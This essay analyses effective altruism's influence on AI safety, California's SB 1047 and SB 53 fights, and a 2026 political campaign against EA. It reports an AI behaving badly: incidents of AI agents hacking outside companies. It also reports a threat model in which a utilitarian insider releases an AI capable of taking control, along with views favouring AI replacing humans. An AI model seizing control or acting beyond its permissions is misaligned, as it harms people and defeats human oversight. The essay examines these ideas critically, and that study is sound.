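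The fraud and the estate are reasons to watch what EA does with money, but they don't show that it will be lenient toward Anthropic. The shares are better evidence. An employee might plan to sell $50 million of Anthropic stock and give all the proceeds to buy malaria nets. If the government paused AI development and the share price halved, the charity would receive $25 million less. The employee wants nothing for themselves but has a strong motive to think a pause is unnecessary. Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules focus on personal gain and might not cover this.

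In *EA Safety*, the blogger Venkatesh Rao (2026) is more concerned with how the movement thinks. Rao has many friends in it and considers them people of integrity. Rao uses "EA formation" for a larger network that includes philanthropy, rationalism, longtermism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry, and argues that its members are good at expressing uncertainty within a model but bad at doubting the model. For example, someone may carefully lower an estimate from 80% to 60% without asking whether another culture or discipline would reject the question. Rao thinks this becomes dangerous when people also feel they must act on the answer, and wants other institutions to check the formation's power.

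Rao's term avoids arguments about who counts as an effective altruist. But it includes AI safety by definition, so it can't be evidence that AI safety and EA are the same thing. The criticism of their reasoning is also hard to test as stated. Karnofsky changed his mind about MIRI, and effective altruists still divide their support between people, animals and AI, which suggests that some of them do question the model.

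### A safety leader attacks the utilitarians

Dan Hendrycks has gone further than most outside critics of effective altruism. His Center for AI Safety organised a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he argues that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of happy machines.

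Hendrycks criticises total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the sum of wellbeing among all beings that can feel, whatever their species. If AI systems turned out to be conscious and able to feel much more pleasure than people, and one data centre could run millions of them, resources would produce more wellbeing if they went to AIs. A strict total utilitarian would then have to favour the AIs even if humans died out. Hendrycks cites a paper in which Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman consider a compromise that gives such AIs 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%.

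Hendrycks concedes that perhaps no utilitarian at an AI company would endorse extinction. But he fears that if the public voted to keep humans in charge of society, a utilitarian might think this sacrificed an enormous amount of future happiness, and might release an AI capable of taking control. He calls the influence of utilitarianism "a severe insider threat" and suggests that the US government may eventually need to block it.

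The argument shows where total utilitarianism could lead, but there is little evidence that actual employees hold such views. Hendrycks points out that Amodei once shared a house with Karnofsky, that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and that the Anthropic philosopher Amanda Askell used to be married to MacAskill. These personal ties are weak evidence of anyone's opinion on replacing humanity. The writers he quotes on handing power to AI work mostly in philosophy or at think tanks. One of them, Tom Davidson, wrote that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover", but he was comparing AI with a single human dictator.

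Hendrycks also cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they believe AI would be morally superior. The estimate would be alarming if accurate, and a confidential survey could check it.

He proposes replacing utilitarianism with "Eigenism", under which people should care more about those they have closer connections with. This fits how most parents feel about their children. But people often have closer connections with members of their own race or nation, and reformers have drawn on impartiality to argue that this is no excuse for treating others badly.

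Hendrycks isn't a neutral observer of Anthropic either, given his role at xAI, Elon Musk's competing AI company. He told TIME that he took a salary of $1 a year and no shares for the role.

Hendrycks's essay still counts against the view that AI safety is simply EA under another name. Worry about extinction supposedly unites the two movements, but it is his reason for attacking utilitarians and opposing EA. He also quotes Torres on longtermism. But he says that people from EA hold the leading alignment jobs at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and have great influence at Anthropic. If he is right, EA has a great deal of power over safety work inside the companies, even though people elsewhere in the field reject its philosophy.

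### The case for working inside

People who take safety jobs at AI companies usually expect someone to build advanced AI whether or not they help. If everyone who is worried refuses to work there, the companies will hire people who aren't worried. Insiders can also study the newest models before the public sees them, and they may be able to delay a dangerous release, which outside campaigners can only ask the company to do.

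Alexander's history of OpenAI describes Amodei in 2017 as an ordinary employee who feared an arms race between AI companies. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed that the companies form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. According to Alexander, Brockman's side usually got its way.

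Critics can reasonably take this as evidence that insiders lose when safety conflicts with growth. Amodei and some of his colleagues then left and founded Anthropic. Defenders say this gave cautious people a leading company of their own, with the standing to call for slower progress across the industry. Gebru would say it added another competitor to the race. Both are accurate, and which matters more depends on whether Anthropic does more to make its rivals careful or to make them hurry.

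People who resign can also be useful. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and said it was "gambling with our lives", journalists listened partly because he had worked there and had probably given up millions of dollars in shares. But a company can't rely on resignations to keep its products safe. Better evidence for working on safety from inside AI companies would be a case in which safety staff persuaded their employer to give up a profitable product and competitors didn't release the same thing soon afterward.

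## A California bill as a test case

Chau's description of AI safety as a "fusion" of effective altruism (EA) and existing political interests came out of the 2024 fight over SB 1047, so the bill is a fair test of it. Anyone can check the drafts, letters, polls and votes from that fight, and they contain a good deal of evidence about how people influenced one legislature. But they can't establish what AI safety as a whole is, because thousands of people publish on the subject without lobbying legislators.

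### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it in February 2024. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied mainly to models whose training cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations. An analysis for legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), put the computing threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model that existed that June.

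Before training a model this large, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a plan for testing whether it could cause mass casualties or comparable harm. The developer couldn't release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and from 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers and called for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for academics and startups.

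Wiener called this "light-touch". He told Kelsey Piper (2024) of Vox that he had rejected both a licensing system and strict liability, under which a company pays for harm from its product even if it took every reasonable precaution. He added that people could already sue a developer for negligence, whereas only the attorney general could sue under SB 1047.

Many opponents worried about open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. They asked how a developer could be held responsible for what strangers did with a model it no longer controlled. Under Wiener's amendments, the shutdown duty no longer applied once a model left the developer's possession, and anyone who retrained a model heavily enough became responsible for the result.

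The Assembly committee supported the bill, but its analysts saw a problem with the rule on retraining. Someone who retrained another developer's model would have become responsible for it only after using nearly a third of the computing power that the bill set as its threshold for a new model. Yet OpenAI had said that 50 to 100 examples were enough to start changing how its models behaved. The original developer would therefore have stayed responsible for many changes made by others. The analysts weren't sure that any developer could guarantee safety under that rule.

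### How the bill changed

The February version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) would have required developers to decide before training a model whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities. Developers who could, and who certified it under penalty of perjury, would have been exempt from most of the other duties. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The committee agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption in June, so every developer of a covered model would have to write a safety plan.

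The committee also narrowed an exception for harms that people could easily cause without AI, limiting it to information that the public could already find elsewhere. Its analysts had worried that the broader exception might cover a robot that stabbed several people, because the robot's maker could easily have done the same with a knife.

The August changes mostly favoured developers. According to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, Wiener removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurred, and dropped a proposed state division to oversee the companies. Chau argued in From the New World that the division was "eliminated in name only". That was partly fair, because the final bill kept a Board of Frontier Models that could approve new rules on which models the law covered.

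### A small network and an open door

Chau and the policy analyst Dean Ball both tried to explain how such a bill got so far. In Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, Chau argues that the AI safety movement exploited a "political vacuum". In Chau's account, academics and companies had little reason to lobby before SB 1047, so lawmakers heard one-sided warnings from the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy funded.

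Ball gives a similar account in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, written for Pirate Wires. He contrasts California with Washington, where the US Senate invited more than 150 people with varied views to a series of forums and then advised against rushing to regulate AI models.

Much of this account is documented. In California, outside organisations can "sponsor" a bill, which usually means they help develop it and then lobby for it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a progressive group called Economic Security California Action, and the youth group Encode Justice. The American Prospect, whose coverage was friendly to the bill, says the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, helped craft it. Ball goes further and says the Center drafted it "in all but name", but he cites no drafts or emails showing who wrote what.

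Scott Alexander, who supported SB 1047, writes on the blog Astral Codex Ten that a personal connection was part of the story behind the bill. He recalls that a former girlfriend explained AI risk to a state senator, who took it to heart.

A small network did fill a gap, but Wiener did not talk only to people who feared extinction. He told Piper that the ideas took shape at salons and dinners with engineers and startup founders in early 2023. Wiener (2024) says in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the startup incubator Y Combinator was among the first organisations he asked for comments in 2023, and that he was still waiting for detailed ones in July 2024. If so, part of the industry had an early chance to shape the bill and didn't take it.

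### The housing connection

Ball also tries to explain why Wiener listened. Wiener champions the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which wants cities to allow more homes, and Open Philanthropy was one of the movement's early funders. By Ball's figures, Open Philanthropy had given YIMBY efforts about $5 million by late 2023. This included $500,000 that the nonprofit California YIMBY had received by the time it sponsored a housing bill of Wiener's that became law in 2021. Ball concludes it is "not surprising" that Wiener shares EA's position on AI.

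If Ball's figures are right, the grants were made, but his conclusion is an inference. The money went to a housing group, not to Wiener, for a cause he already supported. He may have met people through the grants who later talked to him about AI, which would be a kind of influence. To show that the money changed his position, Ball would need a witness, a message or some sign that Wiener would otherwise have opposed rules like these. Wiener's housing connections also don't explain why the state Senate passed an early version of the bill 32 to 1.

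Ball has better evidence for his other explanation, that California's legislators see themselves as the nation's regulators of technology. Wiener argued in a tweet that California regulates technology because Congress won't. He had supported the state's net neutrality law and often cited its data privacy law as a model. If any existing political interest in controlling AI helped produce SB 1047, it was this one, which Wiener openly acknowledged.

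### Did supporters change the subject?

The drafts don't support Chau's claim that supporters recast the bill as a measure against bioterrorism after the backlash. The February version's findings already included a warning about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, and the August version kept it word for word. Neither version mentions extinction in its findings or definitions.

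Supporters' arguments for the bill varied more than its text did. In June, the Assembly committee's analysts quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and described the bill as a strong framework for overseeing AI given that danger. In August, Wiener (2024) told Representative Zoe Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that existential risks of the "Terminator" kind "are not the focus of this legislation". He wrote instead about new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid or the banks. After the veto, Alexander still described the bill as a way to reduce the risk of existential catastrophes.

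Chau is therefore right that people offered different reasons for the same bill, and that Wiener, its author, distanced himself from the most alarming one. But there is no sign that Wiener's reasons changed. He had told Piper in July that he was "not a doomer in any respect". His allies could also agree with him without hiding anything, because testing whether a model helps people make pathogens could prevent an outbreak that kills a thousand people or one that kills nearly everyone.

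### Who joined each side

In August, shortly before the final votes, Ball wrote that almost all relevant parties outside EA opposed the bill. That was an exaggeration even then, since Hinton and Bengio had endorsed the bill and one of its three sponsors was a progressive group mainly interested in sharing AI's benefits widely. Other supporters joined later or became more visible. The Los Angeles Times article *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) lists Elon Musk and the newspaper's own editorial board among the supporters. The California branch of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed the bill.

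These supporters wanted different things. Alexander's anonymous sources say, from hearsay, that a deal combined the safety rules with CalCompute, which Economic Security wanted, but they don't seem to know who made it. The actors' union was worried about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs, and Alexander thought its letter read as if the union would support nearly any bill against AI.

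The opponents were just as varied. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which counts against the view that large AI companies wanted it to crush their rivals. After Wiener accepted many of its suggestions, Anthropic wrote only that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would cripple academic research. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) called for a national approach instead.

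Some opponents thought the bill dealt with the wrong harms. Lofgren objected that it addressed hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. Alex Hanna of DAIR, Gebru's institute, told KQED that legislators had focused too much on existential risk. Hanna wanted them to consider banning face recognition in criminal investigations instead.

Wiener replied to Lofgren that California's legislature considers bills one at a time, and he listed nine other AI bills, including one that would have required companies to assess the impact of automated decisions. That bill would have been more useful than SB 1047 to a loan auditor. Wiener added that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed other bills on his list. Still, KQED reported that a bill against AI discrimination was stripped down that year, so Hanna had reason to complain about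 which harms got the most attention.

### Two polls, two publics

The Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll in which 28% of likely voters supported the bill and 46% opposed it. The full question, reproduced in Rosenblatt (2024), *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, included the claims that SB 1047 would require "small startup companies" to pay up to tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't follow orders from "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. It included no argument for the bill. Very few small startups spend $100 million on training a model, which was the bill's cost threshold.

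Supporters' own polls showed much higher support for the bill. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm found 77% support in May. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, found between 59% and 70% over the summer.

To settle the argument about wording, AIPI wrote a new question with Ball, who opposed the bill. The question mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons as well as the danger to open-source AI and competition. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of the 1,018 likely voters supported the bill, including majorities of Democrats and Republicans, and 25% opposed it.

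This is the best of the polls, and it makes it hard to argue that only a small network wanted such a law. But support varied from 28% to 62% with the wording of the question, so it can't be very firm. Most of these voters probably had no opinion of SB 1047 until a pollster described it to them, so it would be an exaggeration to say they had been demanding it.

### Lobbyists, donors and the same missing evidence

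The campaign against the bill was well funded. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a website claiming that SB 1047 would let China take the lead in AI, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Y Combinator organised a letter in which startups said that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener called this categorically false, because perjury requires a deliberate lie, not an honest mistake about a model.

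In *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz called his intentions laudable but argued that the bill would discourage investment and weaken America's position in AI.

The American Prospect reports that both firms hired lobbyists with connections to Governor Gavin Newsom. One was Jason Kinney, whose birthday party Newsom had attended in breach of the state's COVID rules. The magazine also found that Lofgren and two other members of Congress who opposed the bill had received more than $2.7 million over their careers from leading AI companies, AI investors and their employees. Alexander names the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote and apparently lobbied against SB 1047.

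None of this proves that money bought the opposition or the veto. The three members of Congress represent parts of Silicon Valley, so one would expect them to receive donations from people in technology and to listen to them. Anyone who thinks Conway's donation explains Newsom's decision makes the same kind of inference as Ball, who thinks housing grants explain Wiener's. The case against Newsom is somewhat stronger, since Conway's money helped keep him in office, while Open Philanthropy's went to nonprofits. But both cases lack evidence that the politician would have acted differently without the money.

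People on each side also had private interests in the result. Hendrycks had co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services under the new law. After Pirate Wires reported this, he announced that he would give up his stake. According to a report that Alexander quotes, Li had founded an AI company with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and didn't mention this in her widely quoted article against the bill.

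### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024. The first count was 41 votes to 9, and Alexander later gave the figures as 49 to 15. The Senate approved the amended version the next day, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used for critical decisions or in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. But he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

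In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Alexander doubted that anyone really wanted the bill to cover small models.

That is a little unfair to Newsom, because many critics did want the state to regulate what people do with AI instead of the models. In Fortune (2024), the startup founder Daniel Jeffries suggested rules for autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and scams with cloned voices. Whether this is better depends on the harm. Newsom's approach suits biased lending software, because the state can regulate the bank, which it can find and whose licence it can revoke. Wiener's approach suits the danger that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. A terrorist who adapts a model to design a pathogen won't obey rules on its use, so the law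 has to reach the developer or somebody else who will comply.

### The laws that followed

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had recruited experts to help the state develop safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In 2025, Wiener introduced SB 53, which required much less of developers. They have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model, but according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill sets no particular standards for these documents. SB 53 also dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, but kept CalCompute and protections for employees who report dangers.

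The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the sponsors of SB 53. The Center for AI Safety is no longer among them. The Senate passed an early version 37–0. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that SEIU and Anthropic supported the bill, while OpenAI and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. Newsom signed the bill that autumn.

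This casts some doubt on the reasons Newsom gave in 2024. SB 53 also concentrates on the largest developers and the worst disasters, so he can't have objected to either feature in principle. The larger difference is that SB 1047 would have required companies to prevent harm and exposed them to lawsuits if they didn't, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose what they are doing. He may simply have wanted a milder law, although he may also have been reassured that his own experts had studied the problem first.

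New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It also addresses disasters involving the most advanced models. Wiener has no vote in New York, so his history with housing groups can't be essential to passing such a law. EA could still have influenced it, because national advocacy groups can take the same ideas from one state to another.

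### Fusion or coalition?

If effective altruists and existing political groups had fused, one would expect them to share aims and to work for one another's causes even with nothing to gain. In an ordinary coalition, people with different aims bargain over a bill, support it for their own reasons and can separate afterwards.

SB 1047 looks much more like a coalition. Economic Security got its computing cluster, and the Center for AI Safety its safety tests. Some actors who supported the bill dismissed the catastrophic risks it was written to prevent. Some AI ethics researchers, who might have been natural partners in a campaign to control AI, criticized the bill.

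Ball's writing after the veto also fits this view. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he warned AI safety advocates against teaming up with unions and "tech 'ethics' activists" in a much broader campaign, because he feared the movement might become just another left-wing cause. That warning would make little sense if the fusion had already happened. He also called the movement a long-term friend of people who want technological progress, although weeks earlier he had described its "doomerism" as a threat to technology as a whole.

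Chau could reply that the parts were starting to merge. Alexander writes that people worried about near-term harms and people worried about the distant future had "started to meet in the middle", and that both sides were changing their views. Rob Wiblin, a host of the EA-aligned 80,000 Hours podcast, asked whether the two groups should join forces behind one large bill covering jobs, disinformation, AI ethics and extinction. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors worked together again on SB 53, and SEIU supported both bills.

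But allies often work together for years without merging, especially when they keep winning or losing the same fights. A better test would be a bill that only one partner cares about. Chau's word "fusion" would start to look accurate if the Center for AI Safety spent its money and political favours on a law against biased lending software, or if the actors' union did the same for a law on engineered pathogens.

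## The campaign against effective altruism in 2026

Chau called AI safety a "fusion" of effective altruism (EA) and existing political interests while running an advocacy group that was fighting a state bill. Two years later, officials at the Pentagon and the White House were making a cruder version of the same claim, presenting AI safety as the work of effective altruists, whom they portrayed as un-American.

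### The attacks of September

The attacks followed several warnings from people inside AI companies. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic in a thread on X, which had 173 million views when Johnston wrote about it. About a week later, Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on alignment at Google DeepMind, also resigned and wrote that humanity might be running out of time to avoid a catastrophe. *'Attempted Coup': Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Slams Dangerous Ideology* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that another DeepMind researcher, Josh Engels, had recently left for the testing nonprofit METR.

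Some heads of AI companies also asked for a slower pace. Dario Amodei did so in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk called for a slowdown after several incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies.

President Trump rejected the warnings. On 14 September he phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a live panel and told him that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the whole thing was a hoax. On social media he likened fears of AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

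While Trump disputed the danger, his officials attacked the people who warned of it. That week the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and the White House reposted it. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) had described an organised effort by the administration to make effective altruists the enemy.

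The following week a memo circulated inside the White House. Its author, an outside political adviser to Trump, wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The adviser named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the builders of the network. The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds" but, Curi and Caputo note, never tied these directly to Amodei.

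Anonymous sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil in the midterm campaign because of his politics and his focus on AI safety. Political rhetoric can show who uses a label, against whom and for what purpose, but the memo reveals very little about what people in AI safety do.

### Earlier versions of the charge

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI adviser, said in September that groups linked to EA belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher rules on AI. He had been using the phrase since at least November 2025. It adapts "military-industrial complex", President Eisenhower's term for the generals and arms makers who gain from military spending.

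In the 2025 version, Sacks argued that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured (Fortune, 2025). He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and has listed hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a small group of donors, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin, and Sam Bankman-Fried.

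A list of this kind can show that a few people fund many organisations, but not that those organisations caused the distrust. For that, Sacks would need evidence that people who heard from these groups became warier of AI than similar people who didn't. People may also object to a data centre because it is near their home, without ever having heard of Tallinn.

By April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Sacks had left his White House post and started an AI super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums. He was accusing others of paying to shape opinion while raising money to do the same. That is normal in American politics, and it doesn't make his account of the donors wrong.

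The Pentagon's hostility also stemmed from an earlier dispute over Anthropic's limits on what the military could do with the company's model Claude. Michael led the department's side. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Claude was one of the few language models cleared for certain classified work, and that the military relied on it through contractors such as Palantir. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took formal action against Anthropic on 27 February, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*.

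Hegseth has accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Forlini quotes the remark alongside the September attacks without giving a date, but it sounds much more like a complaint about the contract than one about predictions of extinction. If a company sold the army drones on condition that they never fired without human approval, the generals might reasonably buy from someone else, but that decision would have no bearing on whether AI could escape human control.

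### Sankar's argument

Shyam Sankar published a fuller case against EA in The Free Press on 14 September. Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, the data company through which the military used Claude. The outlet's editors presented the essay as a counterweight to warnings they had recently run from Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and the historian Niall Ferguson.

Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, calls EA "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and makes three separate claims about it. The first is that overlapping fortunes fund both the institutions that build AI and those that want to govern it. The second is that EA promotes a universal view in which neither America nor even the human species comes first. The third is that effective altruists are trying to restrict Americans' access to the most important technology of the century.

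He compares them to Lenin's "vanguard", a small group of revolutionaries who claimed special insight into the future and a right to make everyone else comply. He also mentions Bankman-Fried, who had promised to spend his fortune on protecting humanity.

Sankar's argument could hold even if the warnings are true. Most voters can't check a claim about superintelligence, so they go by how many experts seem to agree. If ten experts testify and one donor pays eight of them, voters deserve to know that before they accept limits on a technology they use. Many people who fear AI would say voters also deserve to know when AI companies fund research.

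### Money

The claim about money is partly right. Coefficient Giving, which Moskovitz funds, provides a large share of charitable funding for AI safety. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, so "overlapping institutions and fortunes" describes them fairly.

The influence of EA donors doesn't explain the warnings Sankar was answering. His essay opens with Coxon, who gave up valuable shares by leaving when he did. Hassabis works for Google, and Musk owns a company that competes with Anthropic. A real slowdown would reduce sales at all of these companies. Sankar could reply that the leading companies hope for rules that hurt smaller rivals more. That is possible, but it would explain the warnings as business strategy, without any need for EA donors.

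Moskovitz and Tallinn would presumably lose money on their Anthropic shares if governments stopped the company from training new models, so their financial interests may well conflict with the aims of their grants.

Election spending supports Sankar in one respect, because the safety side was well funded in 2026. By the count Gage uses, "pro-safety" committees accounted for about 61% of what AI-focused committees had spent by early November. But Anthropic was a major donor to that side, and Greg and Anna Brockman were major donors to the other, so AI money helped fund both. Someone who discounts every argument that AI money supports would have to discount nearly all the arguments in this dispute, including Sankar's, since he is an executive at Palantir.

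Such counts probably miss a good deal of money, because "dark-money" groups, which are mostly nonprofits, don't have to name their donors as super PACs do. Some of the uncounted money may have gone to influencers. *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell's investigation for Model Republic, which is critical of AI companies, finds that more than 80 influencers on X were probably paid for over a year to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers". One post labelled as an advertisement named Build American AI, a dark-money group connected to Greg Brockman and to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

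### Ideology

Sankar is right that EA is impartial in principle. Singer's drowning child argument depends on this impartiality, and effective altruists do send money abroad because it saves more lives there. "Foreigners over citizens" is a hostile description of this, but it has a basis in fact.

William Thibeau, who directs a military programme at the conservative Claremont Institute, had made a similar objection in Compact in July. In the version that Pirate Wires (2026) republished, he writes that a parent loves a daughter's smile more than a stranger's, and that effective altruists regard this preference as an evolutionary defect. The objection captures what many people find cold about the movement, but it exaggerates how effective altruists live. EA's best-known pledge leaves people up to nine-tenths of their income to spend on their families and themselves.

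The bigger problem is that fear of AI doesn't depend on impartiality. If AI might kill everyone, even someone who cares only about Americans has a strong reason to want the danger reduced.

Impartiality does affect some choices. An effective altruist would probably sign a treaty that halved the risk of catastrophe but ended America's technical lead over China. A nationalist might refuse, arguing that the lead protects Americans from a hostile power. They would also disagree about whether AI systems could ever have interests that should be weighed against those of people. Sankar and the memo's author are entitled to tell voters about disagreements like these.

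The comparison with Lenin is weaker. Lenin's party seized power by force, while most safety advocates lobby legislators and pay for election campaigns, and voters and legislators can turn them down. MIRI, one of the most radical groups, publishes its demand for a worldwide halt. The closest thing to a vanguard in the debate is the hypothetical utilitarian insider whom Hendrycks fears.

Sankar also doesn't say who would be in charge if the advocates lost. He complains that effective altruists agree only "that you should not be in control" of the future, and AlgorithmWatch has a similar complaint about the debate over AGI. But without new rules, a few companies would still make most of the decisions about what to build and release, and the average American has no more control over those companies than over Coefficient Giving.

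### National interest

According to Scribner, the administration's main argument is that the view of AI safety associated with EA would let China overtake America. A pause by American companies alone could have that effect, so advocates of a pause need an answer. They usually propose a treaty that also binds China, which would be hard to negotiate and harder to verify. The administration's argument is much weaker against milder measures, such as testing models before release for the ability to design pathogens.

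Forlini reports another motive, a fear that any slowdown could sink a stock market lifted by AI companies' shares. This is also a real national interest, but it can conflict with the other.

Opposing "doomers" and being tough on China evidently don't always go together. Chinese companies need advanced chips to catch up, and Abi Olvera, an effective altruist and former diplomat, says that some of the people she knows in AI safety work on keeping China and others from getting around export controls. Meanwhile, the articles that Dowdell's influencers promoted included defences of selling Nvidia's chips to China. Neither Michael nor Hegseth wrote those articles, so they don't show that either is insincere.

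The national interest argument is most persuasive when applied to what the government buys. Thibeau wants federal contracts to make AI companies disclose the instructions and values they train into their models, submit to audits, and certify that the systems will carry out lawful orders "without an engineer's veto". Many safety advocates would welcome the disclosure and the audits but object to the last condition, because a model that obeys every lawful order can do a great deal of harm if the law is slow to forbid it. Thibeau would answer that elected officials, not a company in San Francisco, should decide which orders are lawful. This serious disagreement about power doesn't depend on effective altruists' views about shrimp welfare.

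### Replies from the accused

Anthropic's leaders mostly answered by denying that they were effective altruists. Daniela Amodei had told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Dario Amodei has also said he isn't a member. The philosopher Amanda Askell, an early employee, says EA is "not a theme of the organization". Yet TIME found deep ties to EA among the company's first staff and funders. The denials may be honest, but they were also convenient for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. They also leave open whether EA's ideas influenced the company.

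Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, defended the movement. EA's donors have saved about 340,000 lives through the charities that GiveWell recommends, mostly those of young children in poor countries. They have also supported bans on the pesticides most often used in suicides and paid for the final trial of a cheap malaria vaccine. This record is a good answer to the charge that effective altruists don't care about living people. But it can't rebut what Sankar says about AI, because success against malaria doesn't show that the movement is right about superintelligence.

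Olvera's other defence is that the critics have mistaken a loud minority for the whole field. Most of Olvera's acquaintances in AI safety work on narrow problems such as cybersecurity, nuclear risk and recording AI failures, and many would rather not use the label "AI safety". Newcomers often join because they care about AI, with no interest in EA, and Olvera thinks the two are becoming separate movements. Olvera's acquaintances are a small and sympathetic sample, but the growth of the field's workforce and the variety of its papers support the same conclusion.

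Some of Olvera's concessions help the critics. One wing of the field puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 50%. After many conversations, Olvera believes that more of these people privately see a smaller chance, and "convey certainty to spur action". If so, Sankar has a point about a group that decides what the public ought to hear. MIRI had made the opposite complaint, that its allies believe the worst in private and play it down in public. Both could be true of different people, and either way listeners would do well to ask advocates for their actual estimates and reasons.

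Olvera adds that much of AI safety, and most of EA, finds the exaggeration dishonest. MacAskill called that wing's best-known book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disappointing. An administration official who blames "effective altruism" for predictions of doom is therefore blaming a movement whose co-founder has criticized the doomers' main text.

### Each side alleges a plot

Johnston, who wrote for the same publication as Dowdell, investigated whether the backlash was spontaneous. Johnston used keyword searches to collect tweets from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack. These included calling EA a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR and arguing that existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary. People had long made all of these arguments, but each became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

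Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people or groups with a stake in the outcome. They included Andreessen Horowitz, the industry-backed political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the Alliance for the Future, which Chau led in 2024. Another was the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes the bond between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley as a marriage of convenience that has proved remarkably durable.

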